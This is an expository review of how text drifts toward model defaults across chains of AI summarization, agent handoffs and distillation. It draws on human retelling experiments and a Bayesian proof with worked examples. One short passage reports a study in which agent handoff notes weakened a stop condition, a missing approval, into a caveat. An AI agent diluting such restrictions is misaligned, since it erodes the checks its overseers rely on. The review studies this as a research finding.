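# Drift toward model priors in chained AI summarization, delegation and distillation

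## What does it mean for a chain of models to drift toward its prior?

A chain of models drifts toward its prior when the text passed along it moves closer to what the models tend to write anyway. Language models increasingly work on text that other models wrote. One model summarizes a report, another shortens the summary, and a third answers questions from what remains. AI agents leave notes for the agents that take over their work, and developers train new models on the output of older ones. Each of these steps can lose information and shift what survives toward the prior.

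Suppose a newspaper reports that Dr. Osei, who ran a trial with 40 patients, thinks a new drug may have shortened recovery for some of them. A model summarizes the article as "A small trial suggests that the drug may shorten recovery, according to its lead researcher." Another model summarizes that as "A trial suggests that the drug shortens recovery." The next version reads, "The drug shortens recovery, making it a promising option for patients." This last version omits Dr. Osei, the 40 patients and the word "may". It also adds the phrase "a promising option", which was in none of the earlier versions but is the sort of thing a language model writes about drugs.

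Single steps of this kind are common. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for summaries that turned a quantified result into a claim about a whole category, put a past finding in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of them and 19 of Claude 2's. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made such conclusions more common for most of the models that received it. Each summary was made directly from the original text, so the study did not measure the effect of many steps in a row.

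### Chains that change the text and chains that change the model

A chain is a sequence of steps, called hops, in which each model works from the output of the previous step. A hop starts with the text or data a model receives and ends with the text or data it passes on.

The simplest chain is a relay. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 100 hops. They ran each chain 100 times. Only the text changed from hop to hop, while the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, stayed the same.

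Delegation between agents also doesn't change the model weights. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had eight agents each play one round of a small game with hidden rules. Each agent inherited only a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor. Context compaction, where a summary replaces an agent's overlong working history, creates the same situation within a single job. Unlike a relay, a delegation chain gains new evidence at each step because every agent adds some experience of its own.

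Training chains change the model itself. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In recursive training, each generation of models learns partly or wholly from data that earlier generations made, and some versions of this lead to a loss of diversity and accuracy known as model collapse. This makes the prior harder to define. In a relay, the model has exactly the same tendencies at hop 50 as at hop 1, so the chain has one fixed prior to drift toward. In recursive training, the fifth generation's tendencies come partly from the chain itself. The inductive bias can stay constant, meaning the tendency of an architecture and a training procedure to favor some patterns over others. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) therefore treats inductive biases as the prior.

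### Two senses of "prior"

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution. It assigns each hypothesis *h* a probability *p(h)* before any data come in. Data *d* then update it by Bayes' rule:

*p(h | d)* ∝ *p(d | h)* · *p(h)*

The updated probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times *p(d | h)*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) illustrate this by asking GPT-4 how long a man will live, given his current age. An age of 90 rules out most answers, but an age of five rules out very few, so the estimate must come almost entirely from background knowledge about human lifespans. More generally, if the data fit two hypotheses equally well, the *p(d | h)* terms cancel and the prior alone determines which is more probable. Under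 certain conditions, a chain of learners who all reason this way provably ends up reproducing their shared prior.

The other sense of "prior" is a model's observable default, which is what it produces when the input specifies little. This sense doesn't require Bayesian reasoning. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models 20,000 times for a story, with no further direction. 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the same eleven words. Just over half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

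Some researchers prefer to stay with behavior. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, describe where chains of texts end up and avoid the assumption that language models have "priors" in the way people do. For one narrow property, however, there is direct evidence that links the two senses. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's output layer encodes how frequent each word or word fragment is in the training text. They could write the model's prediction for the next word *w* as

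*p(w | context)* ∝ *p*<sub>freq</sub>*(w)*<sup>λ</sup> · *L(w)*

where *p*<sub>freq</sub> is the word's overall frequency, *L* is the contribution of the context, and λ measures how heavily the prediction leans on frequency. At λ = 0 frequency has no influence, and at λ = 1 it has the full weight of an ordinary Bayesian prior. When a prompt about finding something opened with "In the Louvre", λ was low; with "In this world" it was higher. It fell as a coherent passage went on and jumped back up when the experimenters spliced in an unrelated article. So these models do fall back on a prior when they have little to go on, at least for word frequency. That says nothing yet about facts or opinions.

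A model's defaults also depend on the task and subject. A model may tend to name a character Elias when asked for a story, but that default is irrelevant to a summary of a council meeting. Its usual level of confidence may also differ between medicine and politics. "The prior" of a model is shorthand for many defaults, so anyone making a claim about drift has to specify which one they mean.

### Where a default comes from

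Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is an obvious source. Liu and colleagues found no trace of the frequency direction in untrained models; it formed within the first few thousand training steps. But frequency in the training text does not explain why the name Elias is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of one of the four models, OLMo 3, and found that the eleven words were rare in the pretraining text too. They were somewhat more common in the later fine-tuning data, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one. The share grew with each stage, from 3.0% of the stories in supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) to 10.9% in reinforcement learning. A small part of the data seems to have had a disproportionate effect. Hamilton and Mimno can only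 guess why, but they suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews work that offers a more general explanation. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences narrows a model's output toward the typical. The paper's own experiments suggest that the narrowing is not limited to a few favored names. When the researchers banned the usual names, the models settled on new ones and repeated those.

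Pretraining and fine-tuning probably both shape a model's manner as well as its content. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three models as they played hundreds of characters and as they answered in their normal voice. The main dimension of variation ran from ghosts and bards at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default Assistant close to the consultant end. In the one model where the comparison was possible, nearly the same dimensions existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore appears to push a model toward one end of a range that pretraining created. It holds models there only loosely, since emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings moved them away from the Assistant end.

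Later training can also weaken a default. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models that had received extra training in reasoning or mathematics, and 12 relied significantly less on word frequency than the models they came from.

### Four processes that look alike

Somebody who reads only "The drug shortens recovery" cannot tell how the sentence came about. Drift toward the prior is one explanation of four.

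Perhaps the models simply left out the doctor's name and the word "may" without replacing them. In one of Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays, a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words, and they concluded that the models had deleted details without substituting generic material. Deletion can still change the meaning, because removing a hedge makes a claim stronger.

Random error, by contrast, doesn't favor one mistake over another. A model might turn 40 patients into 14, or into 400. Repeated chains from the same article will then spread further apart as the number of hops grows, while their average stays roughly where it was. Buskell's *What are cultural attractors?* (2017) similarly distinguishes theories that treat change in human culture as copying noise from theories in which people rebuild what they learn, often changing it in the same direction.

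A chain can also faithfully copy an earlier error. Suppose the first summary drops the "may" by accident and every later model copies that summary exactly. The final text is wrong, but the meaning changed only at the first hop, even if a hundred hops separate the final text from the source. Seeing this requires the intermediate texts as well as the final one.

A chain of models drifts toward its prior when changes along the chain move content closer to that prior, whatever the starting point. If a model's default is moderate confidence, drift makes the cautious report about Dr. Osei's drug more confident, and it should equally tone down an article that calls the drug an undeniable cure. Some handoffs between agents do weaken firm statements. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examined what happens to a fixed restriction, such as a missing approval that should stop the work, when the message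 to the next agent mentions a deadline first. A separate model acting as auditor judged that 28.3% of 120 such handoffs had lost part of the restriction, compared with none when the restriction was passed on directly. The explanation is still open, because either a changed tone or a missing field can turn a stop into a caveat.

The processes also reinforce each other. Every detail that one hop drops leaves the next model with less information, so that model relies more on its default. A low limit on how much passes from one hop to the next could therefore cause omissions that lead to drift a few hops later.

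### Four tests

*Do different starting points converge?* An attractor is a value or form toward which repeated processing moves texts from many starting points. The word describes a pattern and explains nothing by itself; Buskell quotes the anthropologist Dan Sperber's remark that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything". Perez and colleagues found a simple way to measure one. They ran chains of 50 hops from 20 different texts, scored properties such as toxicity and length, and fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

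final = *I* + *s* · initial

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at *I* / (1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. As an invented example, let *I* be 3 and *s* be 0.25, which puts the attractor at 4. A text that starts at 8 moves to 5 after one chain and to 4.25 after a second chain of the same length. A text that starts at 0 moves to 3 and then to 3.75. Real chains may not converge this way. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes earlier work in which some loops contracted, some oscillated and some wandered off, depending on the instruction.

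If a chain drifts toward a prior, texts on both sides of the endpoint should move toward it. Convergence alone does not show this, because if each hop only removes hedges, a cautious text will become more assertive until it matches a confident text that has not changed. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of one passage, from very tentative to absolutely certain, with scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops, the tentative versions had risen and the certain ones had fallen, and all of them scored near 4.4. This is much better evidence of a pull, though deletion could produce the same pattern by removing "perhaps" from one text and "undeniably" from another. However, deletion cannot add hedges, and Ghafouri and Ferrara report that the models added them to the overconfident versions.

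*Does the endpoint match a default measured independently?* Without this check, "the prior" only means the point where the chain stopped. The instruction or a bounded scale might have produced that endpoint, since random errors near the top of a scale can only go down. Zhu and Griffiths ran chains in which GPT-4 repeatedly estimated how strongly a protein affects a gene, and took the final distribution of estimates as its prior. They then asked GPT-4 for separate judgments on new data. On three of four measures, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior predicted these judgments better than one that treated all strengths as equally likely. The margin was sometimes small, with correlations of 0.86 against 0.85 where the protein promotes the effect and 0.79 against 0.72 where it prevents it. For the drug story, the equivalent check would be to have the model write about small trials without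 giving it an article, then score how certain it makes the trial results sound.

Anchoring gives later hops renewed access to the original source or to real data, but its success or failure doesn't show whether a chain is drifting toward its prior. Liu let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier rounds, while the next agent still received only 300 characters. On the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, so most of the damage came from summarizing summaries and a smaller part from the length limit. That recovery does not show that the loss was drift, because access to the record also restores details that earlier writers left out. Liu's anchored notes did contain about twice as many of the games' rules. A failure of anchoring would be just as hard to interpret, since most models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study broadened the conclusions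 even though they all had the original text.

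## What happens when people retell or relearn something in a chain?

When people retell a story or relearn a pattern in a chain, it usually moves toward what they already expected. Most exceptions occur when people need the information for something. Psychologists study this in two main ways. In serial reproduction, each participant reproduces what the previous one produced, often from memory. In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule from data that the previous learner produced, then produces data for the next. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* traces this method back to the work of the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who made serial reproduction famous in 1932.

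### A ghost story and an owl

Bartlett wanted to know how stories, rumors and designs settle into a standard form as they pass through a social group. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter of a book first published in 1932, he noted that these "conventionalised" forms can differ so much between groups that they become the easiest way to tell the groups apart. In his chains, one person read a text twice and wrote it down from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next person did the same with that version, and so on.

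*Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) quotes part of one of Bartlett's chains of retellings, which began with "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. A young man joins a war party, learns that he has been shot although he does not feel sick, and realizes that his companions are ghosts. When the sun rises he falls down, and "something black came out of his mouth." In the first retelling a black thing rushes out. In the fourth, "his soul fled black from his mouth", and in the fifth the soul is no longer black. The sixth mentions only a spirit, and in the ninth the man simply dies. Bartlett had kept the word "Ghosts" in the title to preserve the supernatural element, but the ghosts disappeared from the text anyway.

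English readers knew the idea of a soul that leaves the body at death, so a soul was a natural replacement for the black thing. Other changes are harder to interpret. In the fourth version the man dies at sunset instead of sunrise, perhaps because sunset seemed a more fitting time to die, or perhaps by mistake.

Across many texts, Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, so Dr. Osei and the 40 patients would be among the first details lost. Stories tended to gain explanations and often a moral, while arguments lost the links between their steps and shrank to a bare statement of conventional opinion. Sometimes a conclusion turned into its opposite. Bartlett also noticed that a single omission could cause a series of later changes, because the next people had to make sense of what was left.

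One of his drawings changed in ways that omission cannot explain. It began as an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl and ended as a black cat. The third participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which made it look a little like a tail. Later participants moved it down to where a tail belongs, added whiskers and turned the beak into a ribbon with a bow.

Bartlett also compared Indian and English participants. Each group changed the same kind of material in its own way, and the Indian group elaborated more. This difference is some of his best evidence that the participants' expectations mattered.

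Still, Bartlett reported few numbers and no statistical tests, and Wagoner quotes the psychologist Henry Roediger's complaint that the book contains "not one true experiment". Wagoner defends the method on the grounds that Bartlett printed whole reproductions, so readers could check his interpretation. That is a fair answer to the complaint about statistics, but Bartlett also had no measure of what his participants expected before they read the story. Without one, it is easy to explain a chain that ended in a cat by deciding afterward that English people expect cats.

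*Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett also reported several cases of impressively accurate recall, so his work doesn't show that memory always distorts. In a related experiment, 20 people each retold "War of the Ghosts" at longer and longer intervals, and one could still give the proper names after ten years. Familiar material also seems to hold up better in chains. After five reproductions, the urban legend of the Vanishing Hitchhiker was better preserved than "War of the Ghosts", though not perfectly. This fits the idea of a pull toward the familiar, since a story that already matches people's expectations would change less.

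Deciding beforehand which details are expected improves on Bartlett's design. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment with a story in which some details fit gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. People reproduced the contradictory details in the first two generations, and the stereotypical ones gained the advantage only later in the chain. Surprising details can be memorable at first, so a chain of one or two hops may mislead us about where a longer one will end.

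### Chains with a known expectation

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) used the relationship between two quantities, which is much simpler than a story. Earlier experiments had shown that people expect one quantity to rise in a straight line with another. Their first guesses follow such a line, and they learn it with less training than other relationships.

The experiment had 288 students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a bar of a certain width and moved a slider to predict the height of a second bar. In training, a third bar then showed the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student took a test with 50 widths, half of them new, and got no feedback. The student's test answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. Nobody knew that their answers would train someone else.

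Only the first student in each chain learned from the original data, which followed one of four patterns. With both width *x* and height *y* on a scale from 1 to 100, these were:

- a rising line, *y* = *x*
- a falling line, *y* = 101 − *x*
- a U-shaped curve
- random pairs of *x* and *y*

Twenty-eight of the 32 chains ended at a rising straight line, usually within a few generations. Even random dots turned into a line. The chains that began with the rising line kept it.

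This is much stronger evidence than the owl. The chains started in different places but most ended in the same place, and the researchers knew beforehand which relationship people tend to expect. Omission is not a plausible explanation, because every student passed on 50 answers. Random errors alone would have scattered the points instead of arranging them along a line.

Three chains ended at a falling line instead of a rising one. Two of them had started with a falling line, and the other had started from random pairs. A fourth chain had not settled after nine generations. Kalish and colleagues suggest that people mostly expect a rising line but give some weight to a falling one. If so, chains can end at different answers, and how often they end at each one should reflect how strongly people expect it. The researchers acknowledged that eight chains per starting pattern were too few to measure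 those weights.

They also warned against reading too much into the word "bias". A bias might come from earlier experience or from general limits on how much people can process, so it doesn't have to be innate or specific to the subject at hand.

Jing Xu and Griffiths (2010) created the expectation themselves by training participants on a particular range of sizes, then had chains of people reproduce sizes from memory. Because they had chosen the training, they could predict where the chains should end, and the reproductions did move toward the trained sizes. When the experimenter can move the endpoint by changing what people learned beforehand, the drift is much harder to explain by ease of response than in the experiment with lines, where rising lines might simply be easier to draw with a slider.

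The same pull operates on spoken sentences. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, ran a large online game of Telephone, in which each person repeated a recording of the previous person. They illustrate what happens at a single hop with the sentence "I bought a bear at the farmers' market." Suppose a listener thinks "pear" has a probability of 0.9 in that position and "bear" 0.1. The sound fits "bear" perfectly, for a likelihood of 1, and "pear" slightly less well, for a likelihood of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "pear" is then

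(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.88

So the listener will probably repeat "pear", although "bear" matched the sound better. Everyone after that hears a sensible sentence about fruit and has no reason to change "pear" back to "bear".

Meylan and colleagues then tested which of several statistical models of English best predicted the changes people made. Models that represent the structure of the phrase so far did best. Predictions from word frequency alone would often be wrong, since "bear" is the more common word in many collections of text.

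### Languages that people have to use

A chain can end at a rising line without harm. In languages, the simplest endpoint would be one word for everything, which is very easy to learn but communicates nothing. Linguists call such a system degenerate.

Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) studied chains of people who learned invented languages. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* explains that in this type of experiment, the first participant tries to memorize random labels for a set of pictures, and each later participant learns the labels that the previous one produced. Kirby and colleagues used pictures that differed in shape, color and movement. They showed participants labels for only some of the pictures but asked them to name every one. This created a bottleneck, a limit on how much passes from one hop to the next. An arbitrary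 label is lost if the next learner never sees it, but a label that follows a rule can survive because the learner can work it out from the others.

The languages became easier to learn, at first by losing words. A single label came to cover many pictures, for example everything that moved in the same way. In a second experiment, if several pictures shared a label, the researchers removed the duplicates before passing the language on. The words then developed parts that could be recombined, one for color, one for shape and one for movement. These languages were still easy to learn, but they also distinguished the pictures.

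In 2015 Kirby and colleagues replaced this artificial filter with real communication. Pairs of participants learned a language and used it to tell each other which picture they meant, and a new pair then learned from what they had produced. These chains also developed structured languages. Other pairs kept playing together without passing their language to newcomers, and their labels stayed distinct but were much less systematic. New learners therefore seem to push a language toward simplicity, while the need to be understood preserves distinctions, and recombinable words satisfy both demands.

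The endpoint of a chain therefore depends on what people do with the material as well as on what they expect. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays, each model only had to pass the text on, which is closer to Kirby's first experiment than to his last, and no task failed because "may" had disappeared. A summary that someone has to use might keep more of its distinctions if people can discover misunderstandings, as Kirby's partners could when they picked the wrong picture.

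### A chain that improves

Chains can also gain knowledge. In an experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2021), chains of eight people played an unfamiliar video game one after another. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Liu modeled the chains of game-playing agents on this experiment.

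Tessler's chains passed on the rules of a game that was new to the players, even though the chains with lines and labels drifted toward what people already expected. The difference is that Tessler's players could test the message they inherited. If bad advice made a player lose a life, that player had firsthand evidence for a better message. Kalish's students never saw the original bars again, so they couldn't discover that the rising line was wrong.

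New evidence may not entirely remove the effect of expectations. Thompson and Griffiths (2021) argue in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* that biases in learning and memory can restrict how far people build on inherited discoveries. If so, a chain would make the least progress on problems where the best solution is the one people find least natural.

### What laboratory chains leave out

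Outside the laboratory, people can often reread a text, ask the writer what they meant or consult someone else. Most transmission experiments deliberately prevent this to make the effect of each step easier to see, but doing so also removes some of the usual ways people correct errors.

Additional sources help. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which transmission was better when learners learned once from each of two demonstrators than when they learned twice from one. Presumably the two demonstrators seldom made the same mistake, so the learner could spot mistakes by comparing them. The advantage should be smaller if both demonstrators have the same bias, because they will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

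Practice also helps people copy more accurately, but only the features they practice. Participants usually get a single attempt, so some of the change along a chain might reflect inexperience. In *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes*, learners had to play a sequence of notes correctly ten times in a row before they could continue. This ensured that they copied the sequence faithfully, but the timing was free to vary, and the music still changed from generation to generation.

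Differences in motivation could make laboratory chains understate or overstate how much everyday retelling changes a story. Bartlett thought that people concentrate more on details in experiments than in daily life, when accuracy is seldom their main purpose, so laboratory chains might understate the change. But some everyday listeners are demanding, and in the Vanishing Hitchhiker study people recalled the story better for a strict audience than for a lenient one. People outside the laboratory can also decide not to repeat something, while participants asked to reproduce a story cannot.

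The biggest difference from a relay of language models is memory. Bartlett's participants wrote the story down from memory at least 15 minutes after reading it. A model that summarizes a short article still has every word of it available, so if it changes a phrase like "something black", forgetting is not the reason.

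## Why does the mathematics predict that a chain ends at the prior?

A chain ends at the prior because every learner applies the prior again, while the original text enters only once. This happens even if no learner forgets anything, as long as each is a little unsure what produced its input and settles the doubt with what it already expected. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves this for idealized learners that follow Bayes' rule exactly. The paper is about languages passed from one generation to the next, but the proof works for any kind of hypothesis and data.

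### The proof

A learner in such a chain receives data *d*, for example a set of sentences, some dots on a graph or a summary. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate *p(h | d)*, the probability of each hypothesis *h* about where the data came from. It then picks one hypothesis at random, with these probabilities (this is called sampling). Finally, it generates new data from that hypothesis, with probabilities *p(d | h)*, and passes on only the data.

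Suppose that at some point in the chain the hypotheses already follow the prior, so the chance that a learner holds *h* is exactly *p(h)*. The data it passes on then have the probability

*p(d)* = Σ<sub>h</sub> *p(d | h)* · *p(h)*

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the next learner picks a hypothesis *h′* with probability *p(d | h′)* · *p(h′)* / *p(d)*. To find the overall chance of *h′*, we multiply this by *p(d)* and add up the results for all possible data:

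Σ<sub>d</sub> [*p(d | h′)* · *p(h′)* / *p(d)*] · *p(d)* = *p(h′)* · Σ<sub>d</sub> *p(d | h′)* = *p(h′)*

The two *p(d)* terms cancel, and the last sum is 1 because it covers everything *h′* could produce. So if one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, the next learner's does too.

This shows that a chain would stay at the prior, but not that it would get there. To show that it would, Griffiths and Kalish used a standard result about Markov chains, which are sequences where each state depends only on the one before. If a chain with finitely many states can get from any state to any other, and doesn't return to them only at regular intervals, it approaches the same long-run distribution from every starting point. A hop leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior must be that long-run distribution.

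Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw from a complicated joint distribution. They update one quantity at a time, given the current values of the others. A chain of learners alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis, so it is a Gibbs sampler for *p(d, h)* = *p(d | h)* · *p(h)*. The hypotheses on their own therefore follow the prior, *p(h)*.

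The data also converge. Their long-run distribution is the *p(d)* above, which is what a learner would produce if it had no input and drew a hypothesis from its prior. This connects the two senses of "prior". If language models were learners of this kind, the texts at the end of a long chain should look like the models' observable default.

### A drug that works or doesn't

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about Dr. Osei's drug. A is that it speeds recovery, and B is that it doesn't. Every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Each learner passes on one sentence, either favorable or unfavorable, which misleads 10% of the time. For example, someone who believes B writes a favorable sentence one time in ten. This is a special case of an example by Griffiths and Kalish in which learners choose between two languages.

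After a favorable sentence, the probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973

After an unfavorable one, it is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.308

If the first learner believes B, it writes an unfavorable sentence 90% of the time and a favorable one 10% of the time. The chance that the next learner believes A is therefore

0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for a first learner who believes A gives only a 9% chance that the next one switches to B. Belief in B is much harder to pass on, although the sentences are equally accurate in both directions. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that a learner believes A after more hops:

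| Hops | First learner believes B | First learner believes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The remaining distance from 0.8 shrinks by almost half at each hop. After five hops the starting point hardly matters.

Each learner believes either A or B, so a single chain never settles at "80% A". Even in the long run, about 15% of hops change the belief. The 0.8 is the share of learners who believe A, across many chains or over a long stretch of one. To test the theorem, researchers therefore need to run repeated chains and compare whole distributions, because one final text provides very little evidence.

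If each learner passed on three sentences instead of one, the chance of A after starting from B would be 0.11 after one hop and 0.41 after five. Passing on more data slows the drift but doesn't change the limit, which is still 0.8.

Griffiths and Kalish found the same in a simulation with 260 possible languages. Four of these were compositional, which means that parts of an utterance correspond to parts of its meaning, and the other 256 assigned utterances to meanings arbitrarily. Compositional languages were common when the learners' prior gave the four together half of the total probability, and rare when it gave them 1%. The number of utterances each learner heard affected how long a language survived, but not how often each type appeared overall.

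### What the proof assumes

The mathematics assumes that all learners share the same prior. A chain of copies of one model meets this condition better than any group of people could, but many real chains combine different models. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes simulations by Navarro and colleagues in which chains of learners with different biases mostly expressed the stronger biases ("extremists win"). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists the effect of mixed biases as an open question. A chain of different models therefore may not end at the average of their priors.

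Learners must also know how their predecessors produce data. In the drug example, they correctly assume that sentences mislead 10% of the time. If the true rate were 30% and they still assumed 10%, the long-run share of A would be 0.69 instead of 0.80. It is doubtful that language models meet this condition, since a model reading a summary could misjudge how often the previous model dropped a word like "may".

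Nobody after the first learner can see the source or collect new evidence. Tessler's video game players did collect new evidence, so their progress doesn't contradict the theorem.

Finally, the chain reaches the prior only if beliefs can change from one learner to the next. If sentences about the drug never misled anyone, belief in B would pass from learner to learner forever, whatever the prior. Faithful copying of a mistake is this limiting case. If every model reproduces its input word for word, the chain repeats the mistake and never reveals the models' prior.

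The proof also requires learners to sample from their probabilities, and this condition matters a great deal.

### Picking the likeliest hypothesis

A learner could also pick whichever hypothesis has the highest probability. In the drug example, an unfavorable sentence leaves A with a probability of 0.31, so this learner picks B. After a favorable sentence it picks A, so its choice always matches the sentence it received.

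A belief in A now turns into a belief in B 10% of the time, and the reverse happens at the same rate. The long-run split is therefore 50/50, even though every learner starts out considering A four times as probable as B. The prior has no effect because one sentence is always enough to outweigh it.

With a prior of 0.95, a contrary sentence still leaves A with a probability of 0.68, so every learner after the first picks A and B disappears for good. The outcome changes at a prior of 0.9, which exactly offsets one contrary sentence. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.9 leads to the same even split, and any prior above 0.9 leads to A every time, so an observer who sees only the endpoint can't work out how strong the prior was.

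A learner that picks the most likely hypothesis can also turn a weak preference into a strong one. Suppose half of all sentences about the drug fit both hypotheses equally well. A learner that receives one of these always picks A, even if its prior for A is only 0.55. A's long-run share is then about 92%.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, showed how large this effect can be. Their learners assigned each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as verb endings. A language was fully regular if it put all the meanings in the same class. The learners slightly preferred regular languages, and their prior gave the four fully regular ones a combined probability of about 2%. The researchers then calculated the long-run distribution for learners who picked the most probable language, with a 5% error rate. The fully regular languages had a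 combined share of 58% when each learner heard ten examples, and 84% when each heard only three.

So the bottleneck affects only the speed of convergence when learners sample, but it affects the endpoint when they pick the most likely hypothesis. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths developed this argument further in a 2007 journal article. Kirby's lecture slides, *Innateness and culture*, summarize the lesson for linguists: a very weak innate preference can be enough to produce a strong universal pattern in languages, so the pattern does not prove that the preference is strong. Likewise, if nearly all chains of language models end with a confident text, each model may have only a slight preference for confidence.

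A similar choice arises for every word a language model generates. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a setting called temperature determines how it picks one. At a temperature of 1, it samples from the probabilities as they are. At lower temperatures it favors the likelier words more strongly, and in greedy decoding it always picks the likeliest. Zhu and Griffiths set GPT-4's temperature to 1 because the theorem requires sampling.

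Greedy decoding only roughly matches picking the most likely hypothesis. Repeatedly choosing the most likely next word need not produce the most likely text, let alone text that expresses the most likely hypothesis. Greedy decoding also removes the randomness from writing, so in the drug example, a greedy learner who believed B would always write an unfavorable sentence. With a prior of 0.8, the chain would stay at B forever, and with 0.95, it would switch to A at the first hop and stay there. A greedy relay might therefore copy a text indefinitely or jump straight to an endpoint. Neither result would be strong evidence of how the same model behaves at a temperature of 1.

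### How fast a number drifts

Many properties of a text, such as its length or how certain it sounds, vary by degree. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, analyzed this case for the sizes that their participants reproduced from memory. Suppose the prior is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ, and the learner sees the previous value *x* with some random noise. Its best estimate is then a weighted average:

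λ · *x* + (1 − λ) · μ

λ = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Here λ is the weight that the learner gives to its input, and it is unrelated to the λ that measured reliance on word frequency. If the input is precise compared with the range of values the learner considers plausible, λ is close to 1 and the learner changes the input little. If the input is noisy, λ is small and the learner relies mostly on its prior mean.

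At each hop the expected distance from the prior mean shrinks by the factor λ. After *n* hops a share λ<sup>n</sup> remains:

| λ | Distance left after 10 hops | Distance left after 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 35% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

If the prior mean is 50 and λ is 0.9, a chain that starts at 80 has an expected value of 77 after one hop and about 60 after ten. A chain that starts at 20 rises to 23 and then to about 40. The two chains approach 50 from opposite sides at the same rate.

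The table also shows why short experiments can mislead. With a λ of 0.99, a relay of ten hops would look almost perfectly faithful, yet the chain would still eventually end at the prior. Short chains are still useful because, as Meylan and colleagues point out, they move toward the prior even if they stop long before reaching it. Researchers can estimate λ from the first few hops and predict the rest, as long as λ stays the same.

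Perez and colleagues' straight line relating initial to final scores has the same form as the Gaussian model. If a chain follows that model, the line's slope *s* after 50 hops should equal λ<sup>50</sup>, and the attractor's position should equal μ. But a straight line doesn't show that a chain follows the model, so researchers still need an independent measure of the default.

A looser bottleneck raises λ. If each learner receives several independent observations, averaging them divides the noise variance by the number of observations. If one observation gives a λ of 0.5, nine give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99.

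If learners always report their best estimate instead of sampling, chains still center on μ, but the estimates are less diverse than samples from the prior would be. At a λ of 0.9, their variance is a little under half the prior's.

### How much the source can hold back

Anchoring breaks the assumption that later learners never see the source. Suppose each learner makes its estimate as before, but what it passes on is a mixture: a share α comes directly from the source and the rest from its own estimate. If *D*<sub>n</sub> is the expected distance from the prior mean after *n* hops, then

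*D*<sub>n</sub> = α · *D*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − α) · λ · *D*<sub>n−1</sub>

In the long run *D*<sub>n</sub> stops changing. Setting *D*<sub>n</sub> equal to *D*<sub>n−1</sub> and solving for the share of the original distance that survives gives

α / (1 − (1 − α)λ)

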